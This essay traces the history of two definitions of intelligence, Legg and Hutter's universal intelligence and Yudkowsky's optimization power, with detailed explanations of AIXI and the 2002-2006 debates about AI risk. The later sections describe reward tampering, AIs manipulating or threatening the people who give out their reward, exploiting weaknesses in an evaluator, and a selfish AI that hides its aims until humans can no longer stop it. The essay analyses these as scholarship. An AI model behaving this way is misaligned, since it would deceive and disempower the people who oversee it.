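# Universal intelligence and optimization power: two definitions of intelligence and their part in AI risk arguments

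## Reward, utility and preference: the terms of the comparison

Universal intelligence and optimization power are two proposed measures of intelligence, meant to apply to any person, animal or machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) write that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008) ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". These definitions are worded similarly, but the two measures are calculated differently. Universal intelligence adds up the reward an agent can expect in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting more. Optimization power measures, in bits, how unlikely it is that chance alone would produce an outcome at least as good as the one that happened.

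People who worked with each measure also argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, and in many of their arguments they described the AI as maximizing some number. It is not obvious where this idea came from. It may have come from the universal-AI school, meaning Marcus Hutter and his students and colleagues, or from the rationalists, meaning the circle around Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) and the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. It may also have come from both, or from older theory that both had read. Tracing its origin requires distinguishing some ideas that people call "goals" in everyday speech.

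### A robot that fetches coffee

In an office robot that fetches coffee, the agent is the part that chooses, a program that takes in everything observed so far and outputs the next action, such as turning the wheels or squeezing the gripper. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) likewise describes an agent as a function from sequences of percepts to actions, and leaves open whether it reasons. Everything outside the agent is the environment, including the corridor, the lift, the coffee machine and the waiting colleague. If the agent is only the program, the environment also includes the robot's wheels and camera.

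Suppose the colleague has a button on her desk. When she presses it the robot receives a 1, and otherwise a 0. That number is the reward, and a robot that acts to collect as much of it as possible is a reward maximizer. Building a goal into the agent would tie it to that one goal, and stating a goal in words would require more language than a dog or a cat has. Legg and Hutter therefore used rewards, as animal trainers do, and adopted the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from a signal of how well they are doing. In a narrow sense the robot's goal is always the same, to get more reward, but the environment determines what earns it. In an office where the button is pressed when the robot waters the plants, the same program will learn to water plants.

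One could also build the robot to score each possible day by the number of cups it delivers, and to choose the actions it expects to score highest. This scoring rule is a utility function, and the robot can use it without anyone sending it a reward.

Under ordinary conditions, an observer could not tell the reward robot from the counting robot. If the colleague goes on holiday and nobody presses the button, the reward robot loses its reason to deliver coffee, while the counting robot carries on. If a heavy book slides onto the button and holds it down, the reward robot gets the maximum reward by standing still. It would also have had a reason to put the book there itself, which is reward tampering in its simplest form. The counting robot gains nothing from having the button held down.

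Whether the counting robot is really immune to cheating depends on what its utility function takes as input, which the word "utility" does not specify. The robot has no direct access to cups, only to what its camera reports. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, attach utility to the whole history of actions and percepts. If the coffee score works like that, and counts cups as seen on camera, the robot could score as well by taping a photograph of full cups over the lens as by doing a morning's work.

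A reward maximizer is a special case of a utility maximizer in which the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. Whether all goals fit this special case is disputed. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a received signal. Wyeth and Hutter are more cautious, noting that the theorems that turn preferences into a sum of rewards typically assume that the present state contains everything relevant about the past, which their own setting does not allow them to assume. They set out to extend AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, because in its standard form it models only agents that maximize an external reward.

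Finally, without its numbers, the counting robot has only a preference ordering. It prefers three cups to two, two to one, and one to none, but the ordering doesn't show by how much. As long as the robot knows what each action will lead to, it behaves exactly as before. But suppose it can either bring one cup by the stairs for certain or try to bring three in a lift that sticks 60 per cent of the time, in which case it brings none. The ordering now gives it no basis for a choice. An ordering can decide between two gambles only if, for every outcome, one gamble gives at least as good a chance as the other of that outcome or a better one. Here the stairs give a better chance of at least one cup, but the lift gives a better chance of three.

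Yudkowsky's measure requires only such an ordering and a measure of the space of outcomes. These are enough to grade an outcome after the fact, but he adds that grading a plan with uncertain results would require knowing a utility function. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post reviewing several such measures, would use this difference to separate optimization from agency. In the commenter's view, optimization only moves things up an ordering, while an agent needs numerical utilities because it has to choose among actions with uncertain results.

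### Expected utility

The standard rule for picking among such actions is to take the one with the highest expected utility. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act *A* is

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o\in O}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where *O* is the set of outcomes, *P_A(o)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *A*, and *U(o)* is the utility of that outcome. For the counting robot the stairs are worth 1, and the lift is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. It takes the lift. Now change the function so that the first cup matters more than later ones, with 0 for no coffee, 1 for one cup and 2 for three. The lift drops to 0.8 and the robot takes the stairs. Both functions rank the outcomes identically. The same reversal appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia with a walker, an umbrella and a 60 per cent chance of rain: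 taking the umbrella wins by 5 to 4 under one set of utilities and loses by 4 to 4.4 under another, though the walker likes dry, encumbered and wet in the same order both times.

A utility function therefore contains more information than a ranking, but its zero point and unit are arbitrary. If we multiply the cup counts by 10 and add 7, then none, one and three cups score 7, 17 and 37. The stairs are now worth 17 and the lift 19, so the robot still takes the lift. More generally, if *U′ = aU + b* with *a* above zero, then *EU′ = a·EU + b*, because the probabilities add up to 1, and the acts stay in the same order. The change is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A utility of 37 means nothing by itself, but the ratios between steps stay the same, so going from one cup to three is worth twice as much as going from none to one on either scale.

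Adding a constant to the reward at each step, however, can change which actions an agent prefers. Wyeth and Hutter give a toy environment in which the agent repeatedly chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 in total, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these totals to −2 and −1/3. Action 2 is now better, because a history that ends early avoids most of the subtractions. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin and colleagues on this kind of suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are negative. Adding the same constant to the utility of every whole history, including the short ones, would not change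 the agent's preferences.

Utility and reward also differ in where their numbers come from. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences among lotteries and asked when such preferences are coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion article on rivals to expected utility, if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them, and it is unique up to the kind of rescaling just described. Utility is thus derived from the agent's preferences and describes how the agent chooses. LessWrong's page on the term *utility function* gives the example of an agent that likes chocolate ice cream, which does not pursue chocolate in order to obtain some further thing called utility. A reward maximizer, by contrast, does pursue reward, a signal it receives through a channel that is part of the world.

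### Short programs and the simplicity prior

An agent new to an office does not know how the button works. It needs a way to weight the possible environments, and Legg and Hutter weight them by the length of the computer programs that describe them.

A string of a trillion zeros is very long, but a very short program prints it: loop a trillion times, output a 0 each time. An irregular string such as 111010110000010…, continued to the same length by tossing a coin, almost certainly has no such program. The best one can do is more or less to write the whole string into the program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

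$$K(x)=\min_p\{\,l(p):\mathcal{U}(p)=x\,\}$$

Here *l(p)* is the length of program *p*, and *𝒰* is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) fixed in advance. Most strings are patternless, because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

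The simplicity prior gives an environment *μ* the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in the environment's shortest program halves its weight. Suppose one hypothesis is that the colleague presses the button whenever coffee arrives, and a second is the same except on 12 March. Until that date, both fit everything the robot has seen. If the exception takes 20 more bits to write down, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the first's weight. Legg and Hutter cite intelligence tests as an example of the same preference for simpler hypotheses. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the four numbers equally well and continues with 58.

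The idea has two weaknesses. The first is that program length depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter answer that switching machines adds at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, and that this constant is small for reasonable machines. But weights shrink exponentially with program length, so even a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. The second is that no program can compute *K* for every string; one can only approximate it. In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), which still relies on the simplicity prior and on universal intelligence, incomputability remains the main difficulty.

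Yudkowsky also uses simplicity, but to weight an observer's guesses about what an agent wants, whereas Legg and Hutter use it to weight the worlds the agent may face. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) he proposes a prior over what a mind might want that gives very low probability to overcomplicated desires, such as a lottery having wanted one particular set of six numbers to win.

### What both groups could already have read

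Very little of this was new in 2007, or even when *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) introduced the agent that became AIXI. Hutter wrote that maximizing expected reward in an environment with known probabilities is the essence of sequential decision theory, with "nothing remarkable or new" in it. He cited von Neumann and Morgenstern, a 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, and the 1960s papers in which Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov worked out the mathematics of short programs. He claimed the combination of these ideas as his own. The paper, which founded the universal-AI school, already merged utility with reward by defining utility as the sum of future credits, "credit" being his word for reward.

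Hutter took the agent framework from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which treats AI as the design of rational agents. Russell and Subramanian set out the underlying view the same year: a perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given what it has learned from the environment. They trace the idea from Aristotle through Mill to Frank Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern. Because choosing an action takes computation, and therefore time, they proposed judging programs by how well they do with limited resources rather than aiming for perfect rationality. Still, the utility maximizer was already standard in AI five years before Hutter's paper. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) lists the fields his theory draws on and contributes to, including economics (rational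 agents) and psychology (behaviorism).

Yudkowsky's October 2008 post draws on some of the same ideas as Legg and Hutter's work. He treats Bayesian updating and expected utility maximization as ideals for judging practical methods. He also borrows from Minimum Message Length, a version of Occam's razor that prefers the theory giving the shortest total description of the theory and the data. He cites neither Legg nor Hutter in the post, but in a blog post that is only weak evidence about whether their work influenced him.

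### What would count as descent

The two groups have read so much of the same work that a resemblance between them proves little. Scholars face a similar problem when they work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied from. They look for shared mistakes, because two scribes could have got the same correct text from different sources. Here too, it helps to say in advance what evidence would show more than common reading.

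An early citation would be the clearest evidence that one definition came from the other. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence* page presents Legg and Hutter's definition alongside Yudkowsky's and cites both, which proves that the rationalists knew the rival definition by the time the page was written. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky got his own definition from it. A recorded exchange is better evidence because it has a date and readers can see who changed their mind. One is available under Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* (13 September 2008), where four comments carry Shane Legg's name. Yudkowsky published his definition about six weeks after the post. Legg and Hutter had already published a short description of their measure in 2005 and the full paper in December 2007.

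Borrowed formalism would be evidence of a source, just as a copied mistake is. If Yudkowsky had summed performance over all computable environments with weights of 2^(−K), the source would be clear without a citation. A general liking for Occam's razor doesn't identify a source in this way.

To conclude that both groups drew on a common source, one would want to find the shared idea in the same form in the older work, and some sign that both groups had read it. Expected utility easily meets both conditions. Reward is a harder case because the older literature contains both a utility that merely describes choices and a reward that an agent receives, and a group could have adopted one without the other.

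Independent convergence is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that neither writer got the idea from the other. Early dates and different starting points help. If two writers reach the same conclusion about dangerous machines, one by reasoning from a reward channel and the other from a ranking of outcomes, the difference is some evidence that they reached it independently, although a writer can hear a conclusion first and then work out his own argument for it.

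## 2000–2003: AIXI, Friendly AI and the first disputes about reward

By early 2003 Yudkowsky and Legg were arguing by email about Hutter's AIXI, an agent that only maximizes reward. Much of their argument depends on the details of one equation.

### The AIXI equation

Hutter wanted an agent that could choose well without knowing the true probabilities of what its environment might do. His solution in the 2000 paper was to put the simplicity prior in their place. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes the action

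$$\dot a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=x_1\ldots x_m}2^{-l(q)}$$

Here *a* is an action and *x* is what the agent gets back, an ordinary observation together with a reward *r*. The last cycle the agent plans for is *m*. (Hutter's paper uses other letters.)

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that acts as the environment, reading the agent's actions and printing observations and rewards. The last sum covers every program that would have printed exactly what the agent has seen so far and would go on to print one particular future. Each program contributes its simplicity weight, 2^(−l(q)). AIXI learns by eliminating programs once the history contradicts them, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* explains, and the equation has no separate step for learning.

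The bracket adds up the rewards in that future, and nothing else about the future counts. To the left of the bracket, sums alternate with maximizations. AIXI averages over what the environment might send, which it doesn't control, and maximizes over its own actions. Alternating the two lets a later action depend on what the agent has learned by then.

Suppose the coffee robot has two days left and only two programs remain possible. In a 10-bit program the colleague rewards coffee, and in a 12-bit program she rewards watering the plants. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the robot gives coffee a probability of 0.8. If it brings coffee on both days regardless, its expected reward is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it brings coffee on the first day and switches to the plants if it gets no reward, its expected reward is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. AIXI chooses the second plan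 because the expected reward is higher, without needing an instruction to experiment.

Hutter regarded the planning horizon, *m*, as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. He explained that reward flows only from the environment to the agent because humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He added that this arrangement doesn't stop the agent from becoming more intelligent than its environment.

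### An order of intelligence, and a version that could run

Hutter's paper also contains a definition of "more intelligent". Write *V(p | h)* for the reward that an agent program *p* can expect from now on, after history *h*, when the simplicity prior supplies the probabilities. Then *p* is at least as intelligent as *p′* if

$$p\succeq p' \iff V(p\mid h)\ \ge\ V(p'\mid h)\quad\text{for every history } h$$

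AIXI ranks highest only because it is defined as the program that maximizes *V*, so the ranking gives anyone who doubts that *V* captures intelligence no further reason to think AIXI intelligent. Hutter knew that the ranking needed outside support. He firmly believed that it expressed the intuitive meaning of intelligence, and wrote that a proof of its reliability would also prove AIXI optimal.

The order is also only partial. If one program does better after some histories and worse after others, neither ranks above the other, and most pairs of real agents are probably like that. Hutter asked how useful the relation would be for agents of middling intelligence. Legg and Hutter's later measure removes that difficulty by giving each agent a single number.

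Top rank doesn't guarantee success in any particular world either, as two of Hutter's examples show. In one, the agent's first action sends it to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The agent can't know in advance which action leads where, so whatever it does, there is a possible world in which it ends up in hell. In the other example, one output among *N* earns reward, and an agent without prior knowledge may have to fail *N* − 1 times before finding it. Hutter argued that no unbiased agent could do better.

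AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter added a bounded version, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXI-tl takes the action with the highest estimate. Before running any programs, it searches all proofs up to a fixed length and admits only programs that provably never overestimate their reward. Hutter proved that AIXI-tl is at least as intelligent as any program it could admit, under a separate order relation based on these estimates. Computation time per cycle grows as *t* · 2^*l*. If *l* is 100 bits, AIXI-tl must run about 10³⁰ programs before each action.

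### Teachers who can be manipulated

In his longer exposition of AIXI, Hutter warns that if humans give out the reward, a clever enough agent might increase it by manipulating or threatening them instead of doing its task. He calls this a general sociological problem that any successful AI will cause, because any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. Where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its own reward feedback. Hutter thinks it would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term effects.

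The date of this passage matters for the question of priority, but it is uncertain. The passage is certainly no later than 2007 and may be as early as 2003. The general remarks near the end of the 2000 paper contain nothing like it. Hutter's exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), began as a technical report, *A Gentle Introduction to The Universal Algorithmic Agent AIXI* (2003), and has 17 January 2003 on its cover. But the January 2007 version cites a 2004 book by Hutter, so he revised the text after the cover date.

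Hutter had heard the worry by April 2002. The day after he presented his paper on a mailing list, he got a reply from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who later became a prominent contributor to LessWrong. In *Re: decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) pointed out that in Hutter's model the agent's real goals are in the environment, in whatever evaluates its decisions. He argued that unless the evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find ways of "exploiting vulnerabilities in the evaluation algorithm to obtain rewards" without accomplishing anything, and he gave drug abusers as an example.

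Dai wanted to move the evaluation into the agent and let its objectives refer to the actual state of the world, including parts the agent will never observe. In effect, he was asking for a utility function over the world in place of a reward signal. Without one, he argued, we can't explain why people care about what happens after their deaths. He admitted that his proposal looked very difficult to carry out, since there was hardly any theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs. By his own later account, Hutter didn't reply.

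Dai and Hutter both used drugs as a comparison but drew opposite lessons. Hutter may have taken the comparison from Dai's letter, though anyone thinking about artificial reward would soon think of drugs. Hutter's comparison is also the weaker one. Drugs are bad for people because they damage the body and shorten the life in which a person could enjoy anything. An agent that could secure its reward channel and keep itself running would avoid that harm, and the AIXI equation gives it no other reason to hold back.

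Hutter's claim that the problem has no special connection to AIXI is also doubtful. Agents of many designs could find manipulation useful, but a reward maximizer has a direct motive to manipulate its teacher, because the teacher gives out the reward it maximizes.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design document that the Singularity Institute published in 2001, describes an AI with goals built in from the start. Its top-level goals, called supergoals, are desirable for their own sake. Its other goals are subgoals, which are desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts they will serve a supergoal. The AI also treats the wording of its supergoals as provisional. It takes what the programmers tell it as evidence about what they were trying to describe, since they may have described it badly.

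Reward has no basic role in this design. Yudkowsky (2003) wrote in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, "Reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, not the other way around." Suppose a robot whose supergoal is good coffee is trying out a new machine. It thinks the machine is equally likely to be a good one, which makes a decent cup 90 per cent of the time, or a bad one, which does so only 30 per cent of the time. It expects a decent cup with probability 0.6. After one decent cup, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the machine is good to 0.75, and the probability that the next cup will be decent also rises to 0.75. The robot is now more inclined to use the machine, just as if someone had rewarded it for doing so.

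A colleague's praise would likewise be evidence that the coffee was good. Extorted praise would be poor evidence, so a robot of this kind would have no reason to seek it, whereas a reward maximizer would value it as much as sincere praise.

All this assumes that "good coffee", or human welfare, can be correctly specified in the supergoals, and that part of the design was unfinished. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, pointed out that the Institute's guidelines used terms such as "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions" without rigorous standards for them. He also objected that the book's definition of friendliness required an AI to analyse human minds into layers, from what all humans share to individual personality. Only a superintelligence could do this, which left open what would guide the AI until then. Yudkowsky conceded that the book was "confessedly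 incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. By 2006 he no longer endorsed the book's ideas.

### The challenge to AIXI-tl

In early 2003 Yudkowsky claimed on the AGI mailing list, a forum for people trying to build general AI, that Hutter's agent AIXI-tl would fail a fair test that a human could pass. He also claimed that Hutter's AIXI would be deadly. He kept the two claims separate and measured success on the test by reward alone, so that nobody could dismiss the first claim as a disagreement about values.

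Legg guessed that the test would involve Gödel's theorem. One could reward AIXI-tl for judging which mathematical statements are true, including some that are true but unprovable in a given system. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI-tl would do well at this, because when it was punished for a wrong answer it would work out whatever rule the questioner was using. He expected it to beat humans of comparable size and speed.

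His own test was a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself. In such a game, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A person facing an exact copy can reason that the copy will think the same way and make the same decision. That leaves a choice between 3 and 1, so the person cooperates. An agent that treats the other player's move as a separate fact, with some probability *c* of cooperation, expects 3*c* from cooperating and 1 + 4*c* from defecting. Defecting is better for every value of *c*, so the agent and its copy both defect and get 1 each.

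One reason AIXI-tl couldn't reason as the person does is that none of the programs it consults can simulate a second AIXI-tl. AIXI-tl needs about *t* · 2^*l* steps for each action, but it gives each program only *t* steps. Full AIXI has a similar limitation, since its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI isn't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people don't simulate their copies either, and Hutter had noted that a program can sometimes prove things about a slow computation without running it. The more basic problem is that the equation treats the environment as a program that receives the agent's actions from outside. Nothing in it represents the possibility that the agent's own reasoning is also happening somewhere in the environment.

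The argument might not hold in a repeated game, because "the other player does whatever I do" is a very short program, and AIXI-tl might come across it by trial and learn to cooperate. The test also doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, because his order relation compares agents in the same environments. Here each contestant plays its own copy, so a person and AIXI-tl face different opponents. Later critics added that one can always find a game that favours a chosen feature of a mind, and another that penalizes it. Still, a computer program could easily face a copy of itself, and Yudkowsky had found a real gap between AIXI's assumptions and the situation of a physical machine.

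### Whether AIXI would be safe

The claim about safety came up in an exchange with Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente and expected to learn how to raise a moral AI by working with young AIs. Yudkowsky answered that this method can fail without warning. In his example, a programmer builds a purely selfish AI, believing that enlightened selfishness leads to cooperation. While the AI is weak and depends on the programmer, cooperating does serve its interests, so the programmer sees what the theory predicts. Once it is strong enough, the AI recognizes that humans are worth more to it as raw material and conceals this until nobody can stop it.

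Yudkowsky offered to show that Goertzel's approach, applied to AIXI, would wipe out the human species. The general idea is that as long as humans control the reward, pleasing them is the agent's best way to get it, and training appears to work. Once the agent can take control of the reward, pleasing humans is no longer the best way to get it.

Goertzel agreed that such a failure could happen, but he saw nothing in Yudkowsky's writings from which to estimate its probability. He said he hadn't thought hard about AIXI, and that anything he might miss about it in a few spare moments revealed little about Novamente, which his team understood far better. Yudkowsky thought AIXI was useful because somebody else had already fully defined it, so a criticism of it could be checked. Designers of vague systems could always answer a criticism by promising some future feature, and he complained that Hibbard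 had done this when Yudkowsky brought up the faults of pure reinforcement.

### Hibbard's happy humans

Hibbard's 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines* proposed that simple machines first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. In 2003 he criticized the Singularity Institute from this position, arguing that reasoning must grow out of learning and reinforcement, and that only government regulation could keep powerful organizations from giving AIs selfish values. Yudkowsky was more worried about people getting the definitions wrong than about bad intentions.

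The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's article as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence with such a recognizer for its values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it supposed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He added that reinforcement learning, which Legg and Hutter also used, was a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them.

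Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that the machine wouldn't be making a mistake by its own standards. It could know that a smiley isn't a person and still make smileys, if its hard-wired recognizer gave them a high score. Training wouldn't correct this, because a young AI can't make molecular smileys, so it is never corrected for making them. By the time it can, the sheer number of smileys would far outweigh its trainers' frowns.

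This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that every recognizer would fail this way. In his own *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) denied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated a general problem. He had also revised his design in 2004. One set of learning processes would keep updating how they recognized humans and happiness, guided by the agreement of the people they currently recognized, while another set learned how to make those people happy. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. Unlike the original, the revision allows corrections after the machine has grown powerful. But those corrections depend on human agreement, which a powerful machine could influence, and this is the problem Hutter described with his manipulated teachers.

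The smileys also differ from reward tampering, because Hibbard's machine finds something unintended that satisfies its recognizer without altering the recognizer itself. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought the two problems were closely related. He told Hibbard that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar failure, but that introducing it would have taken far too much space.

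### Who had read whom

The rationalists knew Hutter's work by early 2003. Yudkowsky had read the formal definition of AIXI closely enough to build a counterexample to its bounded version, and Dai had written to Hutter about it the year before. Legg had heard some of Yudkowsky's objections directly, and Hutter hired Legg for a PhD that same year, according to Hutter's *Artificial Intelligence Page*.

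It is harder to say how much of the criticism reached Hutter. The web page for *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), a short version of his theory, links to the AGI list's discussion of 2002 and 2003. He also kept a page of extracts, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. In one message there, Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and concludes from Hutter's work that the remaining problem is efficiency. So Hutter followed the list, but this doesn't prove that he read Yudkowsky's warnings or that Hutter's own remark about manipulated teachers came from them.

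Hutter and Hibbard defended the reward maximizer in these exchanges, while Yudkowsky and Dai argued against it as a design because it maximized a signal that came from outside the agent. Yudkowsky had no objection to maximization itself, since his own alternative was a Bayesian system that chose actions by their expected contribution to its goals. The rationalists kept returning to AIXI as their example of what could go wrong because it was the one powerful agent defined completely enough to argue about.

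## 2005–2007: Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

Hutter's order relation of 2000 left many pairs of agents unranked. He and Legg, by then his doctoral student in Switzerland, replaced it with a measure that gives every agent a single number. They published a two-page sketch in 2005 and a fuller report in April 2006. The journal *Minds and Machines* received the long version that September and published it online in November 2007, eleven months before Yudkowsky's definition.

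### Seventy definitions and one sentence

Psychologists have never settled on a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list 71 definitions, 18 of them from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. They found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition implicitly covers learning and understanding, because an agent without them would fail in many environments.

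Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence already appears in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), with the word "general" before "ability", two years before they published their collection of seventy definitions. The dates suggest that they didn't simply derive their definition from the collection, but they had been collecting for years, so some of the definitions may well have shaped it. They argue from six definitions in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and from ten in the 2007 journal paper. Because they chose those ten for taking a similar view, the agreement among them is weak evidence that psychologists agree.

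Legg and Hutter also discuss definitions that fit less well. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. A definition from 1921 includes both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge someone already has, which raises the question of whether a library is intelligent. Many psychologists define intelligence by listing abilities such as reasoning and planning, whereas Legg and Hutter treat it as the effect of whichever such abilities an agent has. The hardest case for them is a definition of intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity, because it might make a small child more intelligent than an adult. They answer that doing a hard task at once may only show experience, and succeeding eventually may only show that the agent tried everything, so they want to measure how quickly it learns.

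The idea behind Legg and Hutter's informal definition was already fairly common in AI before either the universal-AI school or the rationalists existed. In 1995 David Fogel called a system intelligent if it adapts its behaviour to meet goals "in a range of environments", and James Albus had written something similar in 1991. Legg and Hutter derived their formula, however, from Hutter's order relation, which he had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. They then used the psychologists' definitions to argue that the resulting number should be called intelligence.

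### Why the goal is a reward

Legg and Hutter point out that nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent with no objective, even if the agent is intelligent in some abstract sense. A tester therefore has to give the agent a goal, and Legg and Hutter borrowed the method for doing this from animal testing. A psychologist who wants a rat to find its way out of a maze puts food at the exit, and the rat has to discover that the exit is worth reaching.

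Legg and Hutter knew that using rewards to test intelligence has a drawback. If a rat never reaches the food in a maze, it may be bad at mazes, or it may not have learned that the goal is to reach the food, and testers can't tell which from the result. They also cite a warning that people tend to design tests around human senses, movements and motives. Rats, for instance, learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses.

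The comparison with animals is imperfect, because food motivates a rat that is already hungry, while a number arriving on an input channel affects a machine's behavior only if somebody designed the machine to respond to it. Legg and Hutter address this by stipulating that the agent's goal is to get as much reward as it can.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of such definitions, contrasts Hutter's emphasis on achieving goals across many environments with an earlier emphasis on optimizing reward. This contrast exists in the informal definition but disappears in the formula, which measures the agent's success only by reward.

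### The formula

The agent and the environment take turns. In Legg and Hutter's example, the Two Coins Game, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count of the results will eventually notice and change its guess.

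Universal intelligence combines an agent's results in all such games:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi\qquad\text{where}\qquad V_\mu^\pi=\mathbf{E}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}r_i\Big)\le 1$$

- *π* is the agent. For every history of observations, rewards and actions, it gives the probability of each possible next action. The player who always guesses 1 gives that action probability 1.
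- *μ* is an environment. For every history, it gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *K(μ)* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight under the simplicity prior.
- *r_i* is the reward in cycle *i*, a number between 0 and 1. The bold **E** takes the average over all the histories that this agent and this environment could produce together, weighted by their probabilities. *V* is therefore the total reward that the agent can expect.
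- *Υ*, a Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The measure includes environments that involve chance, as long as their probabilities are computable. No program can predict a typical endless run of coin tosses, for example, but a program can easily compute that each toss has a 50% chance of heads. Legg and Hutter left out environments with incomputable probabilities because no computer could simulate them and because most would contain little structure for an agent to learn.

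The limit of 1 on total reward settles how to weigh early success against later success. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 cycles the second leads 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on when one stops counting, and if one never stops, both totals are infinite.

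Reinforcement learning usually deals with this by discounting, so that each cycle's reward counts for, say, 95 per cent as much as the one before. An agent with that discount looks about 20 cycles ahead. But for any discount, some task requires looking further ahead. A horizon of 5 moves is enough for noughts and crosses but too short for chess. Legg and Hutter also wanted one definition of intelligence rather than a different one for each discount rate, so they made the size and timing of rewards part of each environment instead of applying a discount. The colleague with the coffee button might give the robot ½ for the first cup, ¼ for the second, ⅛ for the third and so on, so that the total never passes 1. Another environment might hold back the whole reward until cycle 1,000. Both environments are in *E*, so an agent's score depends on how it does in each.

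The limit also keeps any one environment from swamping the rest. *V* lies between 0 and 1 in every environment, and the simplicity weights add up to no more than 1, so *Υ* also lies between 0 and 1.

### Why simpler environments count for more

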